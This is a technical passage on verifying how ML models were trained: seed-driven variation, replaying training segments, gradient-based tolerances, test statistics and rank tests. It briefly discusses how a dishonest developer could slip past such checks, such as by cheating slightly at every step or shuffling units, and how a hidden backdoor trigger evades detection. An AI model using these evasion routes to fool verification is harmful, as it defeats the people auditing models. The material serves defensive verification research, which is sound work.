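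The fix also shows how detailed a recipe must be. The team found it in other projects' code because published papers did not mention it. A checker who retrained a model without such a detail might see crashes that the developer never had.

### Why fixing one source of randomness hardly helps

A developer might disclose the starting weights but not the data order, or the reverse. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested whether such partial disclosure considerably narrows the null distribution. They trained five language models of 300 million parameters under each of three conditions and measured how much the final loss varied.

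| What changed between runs | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 0.0082 |
| Starting weights only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |

Keeping the data order fixed reduced the standard deviation by only 7%, and keeping the starting weights fixed reduced it by 12%. If the two sources had contributed separately, their variances would have added up, and changing both would have given

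√(0.0076² + 0.0072²) = 0.0105

The measured value was lower, at 0.0082. Kim and colleagues conclude that a small amount of instability is enough to produce most of the variation. Training amplifies small differences, so either source of randomness can send a run along a different path. Once the runs have separated, adding the other source changes which path each run takes but does little to spread the paths further apart.

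Five runs per condition are too few to establish the exact pattern. If the losses are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of 0.0082 runs from about 0.005 to 0.024. This includes 0.0105, so we cannot rule out from this experiment alone that the sources of variation add together, and the order of the three values may be due to chance.

Two other results support the explanation. Kim and colleagues also averaged the predictions of several models, which helps only when the models make different mistakes, and found that changing either source alone gave most of the benefit of changing both. Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers disagreed almost as much when only low-level arithmetic differed as when the starting weights differed.

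Disclosing only the starting weights or only the data order is therefore unlikely to help a checker much. Narrowing the null distribution substantially requires fixing both, and even then the arithmetic can vary. The finding could also help anyone reusing published measurements, because the seven-billion-parameter runs of Madaan and colleagues, which kept the data order fixed, may still have a spread close to that of fully independent runs.

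The evidence so far comes mostly from loss and predictions, and the distance between weights could behave differently. PolyPythias can be used to check this because it includes six additional runs at 160 million parameters, three that change only the data and three that change only the starting weights.

### Seeds in fine-tuning

Many developers adapt a published model by *fine-tuning*, a shorter round of training on specialised data. If the claim covers only this last stage, the checker can repeat the fine-tuning from the same published model with new seeds. This takes far less compute than training from scratch, but the null distribution can still be wide.

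In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The seed set the starting values of some of these matrices and the order of the data. Three runs of the same recipe scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of 1,000 questions. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than any effect of data or recipe measured in the study.

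The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7. A tolerance based on the upper end would be twelve times as wide as one based on the lower end. The interval also assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, and they don't appear to. Kirouane and Petrocheilos think the result looks more like an occasional failure than even scatter. In the low-scoring run, 41% of answers lacked the final line the prompt required, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two.

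Here the usual margin of error from the number of questions was only 3.4 points. A checker who used it as the tolerance could have rejected an honest run, while the same method would have been too lenient on HellaSwag. The margin depends on the test's length and the model's score, and neither determines how much results vary between training runs.

When a developer claims to have done both the original training and the fine-tuning, a checker needs new seeds for both stages. In their bias test, Sellam and colleagues ran the pronoun training five times on each of the 25 MultiBERTs and averaged the five bias scores for each model. These averages had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with only 0.05 for averages of five scores drawn at random regardless of model. Most of the variation between the models therefore came from the original training. A checker who repeated only the fine-tuning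 on one base model would miss that variation, and could reject an honest release because its base model came from a different seed.

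## Building the null by replaying the same run on other hardware

To test a run claim or a segment claim, the checker should replay the recorded run on other hardware and estimate the null distribution from the distances between the replays and the recorded checkpoints. Retraining with new seeds would give the wrong null, because new seeds add variation that a true claim rules out.

### Reproduction error and the reference distance

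Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, introduced this kind of check so that developers could prove they had done the work of training a model. If the developer saves a checkpoint every k steps, the reproduction error of a replay that starts from step t is

ε(t) = d(W, W′)

where W is the recorded checkpoint at step t + k, W′ is the checker's version of it, and d measures distance. A common choice for d is the ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights.

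The tolerance must be larger than any error an honest replay produces. Jia and colleagues also give it an upper limit, the *reference distance*. This is the distance between two fully trained models that share an architecture and a dataset but have different starting weights and data orders. Two people who trained such models independently would end about this far apart, so a tolerance at or above the reference distance would accept a model with no connection to the recorded run. The rule is therefore

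largest reproduction error < tolerance < reference distance

and the largest error should be far below the reference distance, to leave room for a tolerance between them.

Jia and colleagues measured both quantities for ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 collection of 50,000 training images. Each run lasted 78,000 steps. The table gives the reproduction error as a fraction of the reference distance.

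| Distance measure | One step | Whole run | Whole run, deterministic settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 (sum of the absolute differences) | 0.001 | 0.974 | 0.582 |
| ℓ2 | 0.001 | 0.955 | 0.569 |
| ℓ∞ (largest single difference) | 0.001 | 0.769 | 0.307 |
| Cosine (difference in direction) | 0.000 | 0.914 | 0.460 |

### Why weight distance needs short segments

A replay of the whole run with the same starting weights and data order ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. The ℓ2 distance was about 68 for the replay and about 71 for the unrelated model. Both figures varied by only about 0.3, so a tolerance of 70 could still separate an honest replay from an independently trained model. It would probably detect little else, because there is little reason to expect a developer who kept the declared starting weights but changed some of the data to end up further from the original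 than rounding errors alone took the replay.

The error also grew faster than it would have if the steps' errors were independent. Independent errors of 0.001 per step would add up to about 0.001 × √78,000 = 0.28 after 78,000 steps. The measured value was more than three times as large, which fits the earlier explanation that training amplifies small differences. The comparison is rough because the published one-step error is rounded. Jia and colleagues prove that when hardware adds independent noise at each step, the number of paths training could take grows exponentially with the number of steps. They conclude that a checker must compare the run piece by piece, though their proof does not establish how far apart the paths end.

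Deterministic settings reduced the whole-run error to 0.569 but lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They did not help with ResNet-50, a larger classifier that Jia and colleagues trained on a harder set of images, probably because the settings did not remove its main source of randomness. On CIFAR-10, replaying one pass through the data at a time (390 steps) gave a smaller error than using deterministic settings over the whole run, and it did not slow training or change accuracy.

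In 12-step replays, the learning rate had little effect on the error until Jia and colleagues raised it to 1. The error then increased sharply, perhaps because training became unstable. A tolerance measured at one learning rate may therefore not suit another.

### Scaling the error to the segment

The reference distance is too large to serve as the upper limit for a short segment. A few steps of honest training move the weights only a small fraction of that distance, so a tolerance just below the reference distance would accept a checkpoint that the developer had copied from the previous one without training.

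Choi and colleagues instead divide the error by the distance that the weights moved during the segment:

normalised error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [½ × (‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)]

Here Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the recorded checkpoints at the start and end of segment i, Ŵᵢ is the end point of the replay, and ‖ ‖ denotes ℓ2 distance. A segment counts as reproducible if this error stays below a tolerance with probability close to 1, given hardware noise.

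If the recorded and replayed weights each move 10 units and end 0.5 units apart, the normalised error is 0.05. If they each move 10 units in perpendicular directions, the error is √200 / 10, or about 1.41. If the developer copied the previous checkpoint, the recorded weights did not move, and the error is 2. The error always lies between 0 and 2, whatever the length of the segment.

Choi and colleagues tried segment replays on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, which they trained in 18 segments of 1,000 steps. In some runs they secretly added data to one segment, either 50% more text from the same source or 5% more data, all of it code. Replaying that segment revealed both kinds of addition. To judge how much error was normal, they replayed the honest version several times and measured the distances between the results.

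All of these runs used Nvidia A40 GPUs, so the distances do not show how much an honest error grows when the checker's hardware differs from the developer's. If the checker lacks access to similar hardware, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer retrain a chosen segment and save checkpoints closer together, and that the two sides repeat this until the segments are short enough for the checker to replay.

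### Calibrating on ten GPUs

*OVIG* describes a system for checking fine-tuning that a customer has paid another company to do. The system compares gradients rather than weights, and its null includes different types of hardware from the start. The customer or a delegate calibrates the test before the real training begins.

1. Train honestly for a few segments, for example five, and save the state at the start and end of each.
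2. Replay each segment on every available type of GPU, with the same starting state, data, seeds and settings.
3. After each replay, compute the gradient at the replayed weights and at the recorded weights, using the same batch of examples for both.
4. For each coordinate (the gradient's entry for one weight), find the absolute difference between the two gradients. Also find the relative difference, which is the absolute difference divided by the larger of the two magnitudes.
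5. Keep the largest difference of each kind for each coordinate, across all segments and GPUs.
6. Sort these largest differences and note their values at 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th.
7. Multiply the values by a safety factor. The researchers used 3.

The resulting limits form the boundary. A later replay passes only if its absolute and relative differences both stay within it at every percentile.

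The researchers calibrated on nine Nvidia GPUs, including the A100 and the RTX 5090, and one AMD GPU, the Instinct MI300X. They tested two language models (Qwen3-4B and BERT-large), an image classifier (ResNet-152) and an image generator (Stable Diffusion 1.5). Most tests covered only a small part of each model. For Qwen3-4B this was usually a single matrix of 24.9 million weights, although they also tested about a billion weights.

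An example with invented numbers shows why they used percentiles. Suppose the gradient has five coordinates and honest replays on two GPUs give these absolute differences, in millionths.

| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Coordinate 4 | Coordinate 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| GPU B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Larger of the two | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 8 |

The bottom row has a median of 2 and a maximum of 8, so the tripled limits are 6 and 24. A dishonest run that is off by 7 in every coordinate exceeds the median limit, and one that is off by 25 in one coordinate and by 1 in the rest exceeds the maximum limit. A test of the ℓ2 distance would pass both, because their distances are 15.7 and 25.1, while the larger honest distance is 8.9, which gives a tripled limit of 26.7.

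Comparing gradients can distinguish equal weight changes that have very different effects. If a weight shifts by d where the curvature of the loss is h, its gradient changes by about h × d. A shift of 0.01 changes the gradient by 1 where the curvature is 100 but by only 0.001 where it is 0.1, even though the weight distance is the same. Training software may also cap or rescale updates, which can shrink the effect of cheating on the weights.

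The same formula implies that a change in a direction with almost no curvature barely alters the gradient, so the change could pass undetected. The researchers therefore aim to catch only deviations that are visible in the gradients.

They also compared the two measurements directly by simulating a developer who adds a push towards chosen wrong answers to the training updates, as strong as the check allows. The table shows how many of the targeted answers the developer changed when the checker used ℓ2 weight distance, with a tolerance taken from honest replays.

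| Model | 1-step segments | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| ResNet-152 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the checker used gradient percentiles, the developer changed none of the answers at any segment length. The targets were easy because the models had only narrowly preferred the right answer, and the experiment covers only one attack method. It still supports the case for short segments, because the weight-distance test became more permissive as honest errors accumulated, and for ResNet-152 even a one-step segment was too long.

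### How often honest replays fail

*OVIG* estimated the false-rejection rate under a fixed configuration by calibrating on the first 100 steps of a run and testing the next 3,000, without the safety factor. Across seven configurations, the highest rate was 0.433%, or 13 steps in 3,000. Honest differences are usually largest early in training, so a boundary set from the first steps tends to be lenient later.

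The researchers then applied the boundary, with its safety factor of 3, to configurations other than the one they had calibrated it on. They varied the dataset, the maximum input length, the layers being trained and the checker's GPU. The false-rejection rate averaged 0.055%, with a maximum of 1.1%.

The mean makes the test look slightly better than it is. It covers 31 combinations of 1,000 one-step segments each, and in 11 of them the calibration and the test used the same configuration. Of the 17 false rejections, 11 came from a single combination, with calibration on mathematics problems and testing on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The reverse combination produced none. Switching between an L4, an RTX 4090 and an RTX PRO 4500 also produced none, but all three are Nvidia GPUs, so this is little evidence about switching to another manufacturer.

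These rates are per segment. A checker who tests 25 segments, each with a 1.1% chance of false rejection, would reject an honest run about 24% of the time if the errors were independent.

Because the boundary comes from the largest differences observed, a single unusual segment can determine much of it. With ten calibration segments of 200 steps, leaving out one segment lowered the median limit on relative differences by as much as 83%. With 80 segments, leaving one out could still lower it by 55%. Two checkers who followed the same procedure could therefore get very different boundaries if they replayed different segments.

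### Calibration for particular hardware

Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, encountered the problem of rare large differences in a system that uses trusted hardware to check training. A protected area of the main processor, running code that outsiders can verify, recomputes a random sample of the gradients that an untrusted GPU supplies. To limit what the model reveals about any one person's data, the training method caps the length of each example's gradient (clipping) and then adds noise.

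Most honest discrepancies between the GPU and the processor were tiny, but a few were about ten times larger than usual. These typically came from steps in which an example's gradient was close to the cap, so a rounding difference changed how much the software shortened it. Ge and colleagues point out that no single tolerance handles this well. A tolerance near the typical discrepancy would stop honest runs, while one near the largest would let a dishonest GPU deviate by that much at every step.

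In their solution, the processor first recomputes the gradient in 32-bit arithmetic and compares it with the GPU's answer. If the two differ by more than a low threshold, the processor repeats the calculation in 64-bit arithmetic and accepts the step only if the GPU's answer is close to this more precise result. To make it harder to cheat by a small amount at every step, the processor also adds up the small discrepancies, counts the steps that needed the second calculation, and stops training if either total passes a limit. An image classifier in the same study had no such rare large discrepancies and did not need the 64-bit stage, so the shape of the null depends on the training recipe as well as the hardware.

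Ge and colleagues treat their settings as valid only for the pairing of GPU and trusted processor on which they measured them. Switching to another family of GPU requires a new calibration. New GPU software requires new checks, and a new calibration if honest discrepancies fall outside the old range. The limits on the totals also depend on the length of the run, because a longer honest run accumulates more discrepancy.

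They are also cautious about error rates. They aimed for a false-rejection probability of at most 1 in 1,000 for each family of models, but calculated most of these probabilities from the runs they had used to choose the settings. They warn that such figures only check the calibration and do not predict results in future runs. They tested only one new run, a language model trained with a fresh seed, and put its false-rejection probability below 4 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰. That figure applies only to that run, because it reflects the random choice of which steps to check and not how the discrepancies might differ in another run.

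The boundary in *OVIG* uses the largest difference for each coordinate, so every replay used in the calibration must pass, however badly the boundary would fit the next run. A rate measured on those replays could therefore be very misleading. The published rates avoid this by using other steps, but in the fixed-configuration tests these were later steps of the same run. A more demanding test would hold back entire runs, and at least one type of GPU, until the boundary was final.

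### Tolerances for single operations

Several of the same researchers had earlier developed a similar calibration for inference (running a finished model) in *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025). *TAO* sets a separate tolerance for each operator, a basic calculation such as one matrix multiplication. The researchers ran 50 inputs through each model on four types of Nvidia GPU (RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100) and compared every operator's output between each pair of GPUs. To set the tolerance, they took the largest difference at each percentile and multiplied it by 3.

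If two parties disagree about a model's output, they compare intermediate results and narrow the dispute to one operator. By then they agree on that operator's inputs, so errors from earlier in the calculation no longer matter. In tests with 1,000 inputs, honest runs of three models caused no disputes, which is still compatible with a true dispute rate of up to about 0.3%.

A single operator is also simple enough for a formula to limit its rounding error. Adding up n numbers one after another gives an error of at most

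ku / (1 − ku) × the sum of their magnitudes

where k = n − 1 is the number of additions and u is the largest relative error of one rounding, 2⁻²⁴ in the 32-bit format. For 4,096 numbers, the first factor is about 0.00024. Rounding errors usually cancel in part, so Yao and colleagues also use a limit of roughly 4u√k, or 0.000015 here, which holds with a probability of at least 99.93%.

Measured differences between GPUs were smaller still. For transformers, the type of network behind most language models, they were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits. Simulated attackers changed up to 2.4% of the targeted outputs of the language model Qwen3-8B while staying within the probabilistic limit, but none when they had to stay within the measured tolerances. Limits calculated from a formula don't require anyone to trust the person who did the calibration, but they would be hard to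 apply to training. Yao and colleagues consider it impractical to carry these limits through even one pass of a deep network, and a training segment repeats such passes many times.

### Exact replay

If every honest replay gives identical bits, the tolerance can be zero, and the checker can compare hashes instead of measuring distances.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh reproduced the training of a ResNet-50 image classifier and of GPT-2 across three types of GPU, the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti. Their method computes each operation in 64-bit arithmetic and then rounds the result to 32 bits. Results from different GPUs vary slightly in 64 bits but nearly always round to the same 32-bit number. The exceptions lie close to the midpoint between two such numbers. When rounding to whole numbers, for instance, one GPU might compute 2.4999 and round down to 2, while another computes 2.5001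 and rounds up to 3. The developer records which way the close cases were rounded, and the checker rounds them the same way.

The developer has to make this record during the original training, so the method does not work on a model already trained without one. *OVIG* points out that the record must also cover the whole model, even when fine-tuning changes only a small part of it. Donaghy and colleagues needed no such record for Open-1B, whose arithmetic gives the same bits on all supported hardware, but they too had to prepare before training started.

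Exact replay also doesn't measure how serious a mismatch is. A developer who recorded one setting wrongly would fail in the same way as one who invented the dataset, and the checker would need other evidence to tell them apart.

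## Choosing what to measure

Unless a replay is exact, the checker has to choose a test statistic. A useful statistic must vary little between honest runs and change a lot when there is an alteration. The number of weights in a model, for example, fails the second requirement. It is the same for every honest run, but secret training data would not change it.

The power of the test depends on how far an alteration shifts the score relative to the spread of scores from honest retraining. Suppose honest scores follow a bell curve that the checker knows exactly, and the checker rejects scores in the lowest 5% of that curve. The test then has a 26% chance of catching an alteration that lowers the score by one standard deviation, a 64% chance for two standard deviations, and a 91% chance for three.

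A poor choice of measurement does not in itself harm honest developers. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) prove that their test for whether two models are related gives valid p-values with any statistic, so the choice of statistic affects only the test's power. Similarly, when a checker ranks a release among reproductions, an honest release is equally likely to take any rank, whatever the checker measures, as long as the results did not influence the choice of measurement.

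### Weight distance and reordered units

Weight distance and the gradient comparisons in *OVIG* suit replays, which start from the recorded weights. Weight distance works badly for reproductions with new seeds, because very different weights can compute the same function.

The layers of a network contain hidden units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple function and passes on the result. Take a network with one input x and two hidden units:

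output = 2 × r(3x) + 5 × r(x)

A network with two hidden units might compute 2 × r(3x) + 5 × r(x), where r(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Swapping the two units gives 5 × r(x) + 2 × r(3x), which is the same for every x. But if the file lists the two input weights and then the two output weights, the swap changes the list from (3, 1, 2, 5) to (1, 3, 5, 2). The ℓ2 distance between these lists is √26, or about 5.1, although the networks behave identically.

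According to *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022), a network with three layers of 512 units has more than 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent orderings of its units, and only the seed determines which one a run reaches. The weights from independent runs therefore end far apart even if the runs have learned much the same thing.

The null distribution can still be narrow. The image classifiers that Jia and colleagues trained independently lay about 71 units apart, give or take 0.3. But altering a model barely changes this distance. In a space with so many dimensions, an edit to the weights will probably be almost perpendicular to the line between two independent models. An edit of 5 units would then increase the distance from 71 to √(71² + 5²), or 71.18, which is well within the normal variation of 0.3.

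A checker could first try to put the units in matching order. Ainsworth and colleagues do this by pairing units with similar weights, which usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes. But transformers allow many other changes that leave the function intact. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) describe several, such as rotating the vectors that pass between layers and adjusting the weights to compensate. They found that reordering alone often fails to align two transformers.

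In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) measured alignment by blending the weights of two models in different proportions. If the models are well aligned, the blends should work about as well as the originals. For independently trained Pythia models with one billion parameters, the loss of the worst blend was 4.60 above the average loss of the two originals. The gap was 4.75 after pairing similar weights, but learning the best transformations reduced it to 0.23.

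Good alignment between two models' weights would be weak evidence for a claim about how a model was trained, because models can align well without having shared any data. Ainsworth and colleagues aligned and merged two models trained on separate datasets, and the merged model had a lower test loss than either original.

Comparing weights is more useful against a developer who secretly started from someone else's model. Further training usually leaves the units in their original places, and Zhu and colleagues' test relies on this:

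1. Measure how similar the weights of the two models are.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of one model at random and measure again.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times, and count how often a shuffled copy is at least as similar as the original.

If the two models had independent starting weights, the original order should be equally likely to take any rank among the shuffled copies. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/100. The checker needs no reproductions. Zhu and colleagues applied such tests to all 210 pairs among 21 published models and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had received 750 billion tokens of further training.

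A dishonest developer could defeat this test by shuffling the units before publication. Zhu and colleagues therefore offer a second test that matches the units first. It withstands shuffling but does not guarantee exact p-values.

### Loss and benchmark averages

Validation loss, the loss on text held back from training, depends only on a model's outputs, so reordering the units does not change it. It also varies little between honest runs, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

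Benchmark scores are often noisier than loss, partly because they count each answer as right or wrong. A tiny change in probabilities can flip an answer, and a large one may not. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary scores with bits per byte, a form of loss that measures how much probability a model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. They calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for each measurement. The signal was the largest difference between any two of 25 models trained on different datasets, and the noise was the variation between the last few checkpoints of a run.

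| Benchmark | Ratio with the usual score | Ratio with bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing sentence endings) | 11.8 | 14.9 |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 6.6 | 44.8 |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 |
| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | 1.2 | 7.0 |

These ratios are for models with one billion parameters. They would overstate a checker's chances of finding a small amount of secret data, because the 25 datasets differed from each other by much more than a small addition. They are more useful for choosing between measurements. Heineman and colleagues also found that benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints tended to vary more between seeds (R² of 0.82 for new starting weights and 0.86 for new data orders). A checker could therefore use the last checkpoints of one reproduction to rule out erratic measurements before training more reproductions.

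A smaller benchmark is sometimes better. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, Heineman and colleagues got a higher signal-to-noise ratio from 16 selected subjects than from the full test. Some of the discarded subjects probably added mostly noise. Half of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

A narrow spread can also mean that a test measures almost nothing. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, the seven-billion-parameter models of Madaan and colleagues averaged 25.86% when they had to choose a letter from A to D. Their standard deviation was only 0.49 points, but an alteration that destroyed the models' knowledge could hardly have lowered the score. When Madaan and colleagues instead compared the probabilities of the answer texts, the average on the same questions rose to 37.47% and the standard deviation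 fell to 0.12 points.

The most stable measurement may not be the most informative. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model scored very differently on many benchmarks. HellaSwag and perplexity (another way of expressing the loss) were relatively stable, but the paper warns that perplexity alone is an unreliable sign of what a model can do.

### Agreement on individual answers

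Two models that each score 80% on a test might make exactly the same mistakes or disagree on as many as 40% of the items. Counting how often they agree can therefore reveal differences that cancel out in an average.

Sellam and colleagues measured agreement between fine-tuned MultiBERTs. Some pairs of models shared the same pretraining and differed only in the fine-tuning seed, while others differed in both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. For MNLI, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. HANS tests the same skill with sentence pairs that share most of their words, such as "the judge thanked the clerk" and "the clerk thanked the judge". In its non-entailment items, the second sentence does not follow from the first, so a model that relies on shared words gets them wrong.

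| Test | Agreement, same original training | Agreement, different original training |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS, all items | 92.2% | 88.1% |
| HANS, non-entailment items | 88.3% | 81.9% |

Accuracy on the non-entailment items varied by nearly 20 points depending on the original training seed. The models were fine-tuned on MNLI, and Sellam and colleagues conclude that seeds matter more when test items differ from the training data. A checker who tested only on MNLI would underestimate how much honest models vary.

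van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between the PolyPythias with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Between models trained with different seeds, kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training, although accuracy was generally consistent. On a test with four equally common answers, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell as the models became more accurate.

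To use agreement as a test statistic, the checker can calculate the release's average agreement with the reproductions, then see whether it is unusually low compared with the reproductions' agreement with one another. Ten reproductions form 45 pairs, but these are not independent observations, because each reproduction belongs to nine of them.

Agreement still misses some changes. If one model gives an answer a probability of 90% and another gives it 80%, both choose it. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, instead compared the probabilities of every possible next token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

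KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the two models give to the same token, and the sum covers all tokens. The divergence is 0 only if the models give identical probabilities. With two possible tokens, the example gives 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037. The method requires both models to divide text into the same tokens, which they do here because the recipe fixes how text is divided.

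### Where honest models differ most

Fehlauer and colleagues used this measure on five seeds of each PolyPythias size. By the end of training, the models gave similar predictions for common words and for grammatical words such as "the". They differed much more on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. For rare words, the trained models were even less alike than before training, when they all gave nearly equal probabilities to every token. The loss fell steadily throughout and did not reflect this divergence. The sample was only 4,662 tokens, and the largest models had only 410 million parameters. Larger models in the study became more alike late in training, so the differences may be smaller in current models.

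Other measurements also show averages varying less than particular behaviours. On the pronoun test described earlier, the MultiBERTs had similar accuracy but very different gender-bias scores. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, the average over several tasks varied by 0.5 points across three seeds, while the score for grammar alone varied by 1.6 points. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that scores for human-like reasoning biases varied somewhat more between fine-tuning seeds than MMLU scores did. For some biases, one seed gave a score near zero and another gave a much higher one.

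Some of this spread may come from poor tests rather than real differences between models. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect this of their own gender-bias results, because such tests are often small or badly written. More and better questions would narrow the null distribution if the tests are at fault, but would not help where the models really do behave differently.

Most particular behaviours may be stable. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 3,264 combinations of grammatical construction and training setup, using a learning score from 0 to 1. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring seeds had a median of 0.020, but was 0.160 or more in a tenth of the cases. A checker who picks a behaviour without measuring its spread could easily choose one of these variable cases.

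The fine-tuning study by Kirouane and Petrocheilos reverses the usual pattern. Test scores varied widely between seeds, but all three fine-tuned models reasoned almost entirely in Greek, which the original model had never done in 1,000 attempts. The language of reasoning would therefore be an excellent statistic for catching a developer who had skipped the fine-tuning, since honest runs hardly differ on it and skipping the fine-tuning would change it almost as much as possible. It would do little to reveal a false claim about which Greek texts the developer had used.

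### How an average hides a small change

Suppose a test has 10,000 items and honest models' scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, about the same as for MMLU above. An alteration affects only 50 of the items. Honest models get 40 of these right on average, while the altered model gets 30. Its overall score falls by 10 items in 10,000, or 0.1 points. On the 50 items alone, it falls from 80% to 60%.

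The table shows the chance of catching the alteration if the tolerance again rejects the lowest 5% of honest scores.

| What the checker scores | Honest standard deviation | Drop | Drop in standard deviations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 items | 0.5 points | 0.1 points | 0.2 | 7% |
| The 50 items, if honest runs agree closely | 5 points | 20 points | 4 | 99% |
| The 50 items, if honest runs differ widely | 20 points | 20 points | 1 | 26% |

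The full test is nearly useless because it catches little more than the 5% of altered releases that random rejection would catch. Testing only the affected items solves the problem if honest models score similarly on them. If their scores vary as much as in the last row, most altered releases will still pass.

A very stable average can reveal smaller alterations. HellaSwag has 10,042 items, and the final scores of Madaan and colleagues' models had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, or about 12 items. The test would almost certainly detect an alteration that turned 50 correct answers into wrong ones, since the score would fall by about four standard deviations. It would still miss the loss of 10 correct answers in the example about four times in five.

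To score the affected items separately, the checker also has to know which they are, and this is especially difficult with a backdoor. If a certain phrase made the release print a secret password, a single test with that phrase would expose the backdoor, because no honest reproduction would print the password. A checker who doesn't know the phrase can only look for side effects on other inputs. These may be slight, and if they appear mainly on rare words or unusual sentences, they fall where honest models already differ most.

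### Fixing the measurement in advance

The checker must choose the statistic before examining the release. Every honest model is unusual in some way, so a checker who looks for an oddity and then tests for it will probably find one. The original BERT, for example, beat all 25 MultiBERTs at recognising duplicate questions. If the recipes had been identical, an honest model would come first on any one test chosen in advance with probability 1/26, or 3.8%. Someone who noticed this result and reported only that test would seem to have evidence against the developer. A checker can adjust the tolerance for the number of measurements tried, but only if that number is known. A friendly checker could also help a dishonest developer by trying different statistics until the release passed.

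The plan should specify the benchmark's format as well as its name, since the two MMLU formats gave averages more than 11 points apart. It should also fix the prompts, the scoring rule, the software version and the direction of any difference that will count as a failure. Kirouane and Petrocheilos similarly wrote down what improvement would count as success before a later round of training. One result improved by 9.1 points but did not meet that standard, and they reported it as a miss.

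The checker can choose a statistic by experimenting on models other than the release. One way is to alter some reproductions deliberately, for example by adding undisclosed data, and see which measurements reveal the change. The reproductions used for this should not also set the tolerance. With only a few runs, some measurements will look stable by luck, and picking the most stable one would make the tolerance too strict for honest releases. Setting the tolerance with fresh reproductions avoids this but takes considerable compute. Runs of a smaller model could narrow the choice with less compute, if the same measurements remain stable at full size.

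A developer who knows the test items before finishing the release could train the model to pass them. To prevent this, the checker can keep the test plan secret and publish only its hash. When the checker reveals the plan after the test, others can use the hash to confirm that it was not changed.

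## Setting the tolerance from a small number of runs

If high scores on the chosen statistic are suspicious, the simplest tolerance is the highest score among the reproductions, and the release fails if it scores above that. This rule works for a null distribution of any shape, but with few reproductions it will reject many honest releases.

### The rank test

Runs are *exchangeable* if shuffling their labels would not change the probability of any set of results. If a developer honestly follows the recipe once and a checker then follows it n times, the release and the reproductions are exchangeable because only their labels distinguish them. They are not exchangeable if the developer selected the release from several runs.

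One of the n + 1 runs must have the highest score, and each is equally likely to be that run. The false-rejection rate is therefore

α = 1 / (n + 1)

*Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (Kuchibhotla, 2020) shows that every ordering of exchangeable scores is equally likely, whatever their distribution. This is exact even for two or three runs. A checker can use it to calculate how many reproductions a particular α requires.

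| False-rejection rate, α | Reproductions needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |

A checker needs at least 19 reproductions to reject a model by rank alone at α = 5%, and few published sets of models are that large. Most models above a billion parameters have at most three seeds, for which the smallest possible α is 25%. With the ten PolyPythias runs at each size, it is 9.1%, and with the 25 MultiBERTs, it is 3.8%.

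With 19 reproductions, α is exactly 5% if the release fails only when it has the highest score. With 25, the same rule gives 3.8%, and failing the second-highest score as well gives 7.7%. The next number that gives exactly 5% is 39, where the release fails if it ranks in the top two of 40 places. If very low scores are suspicious too, the checker also needs 39 reproductions for an α of 5%, because an honest release can then fail by ranking either highest or lowest.

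Benchmark scores often tie because they count correct answers. Kuchibhotla breaks ties by adding a tiny random number to each score. A checker could instead let a release pass when it ties with the highest-scoring reproduction, which can only lower α.
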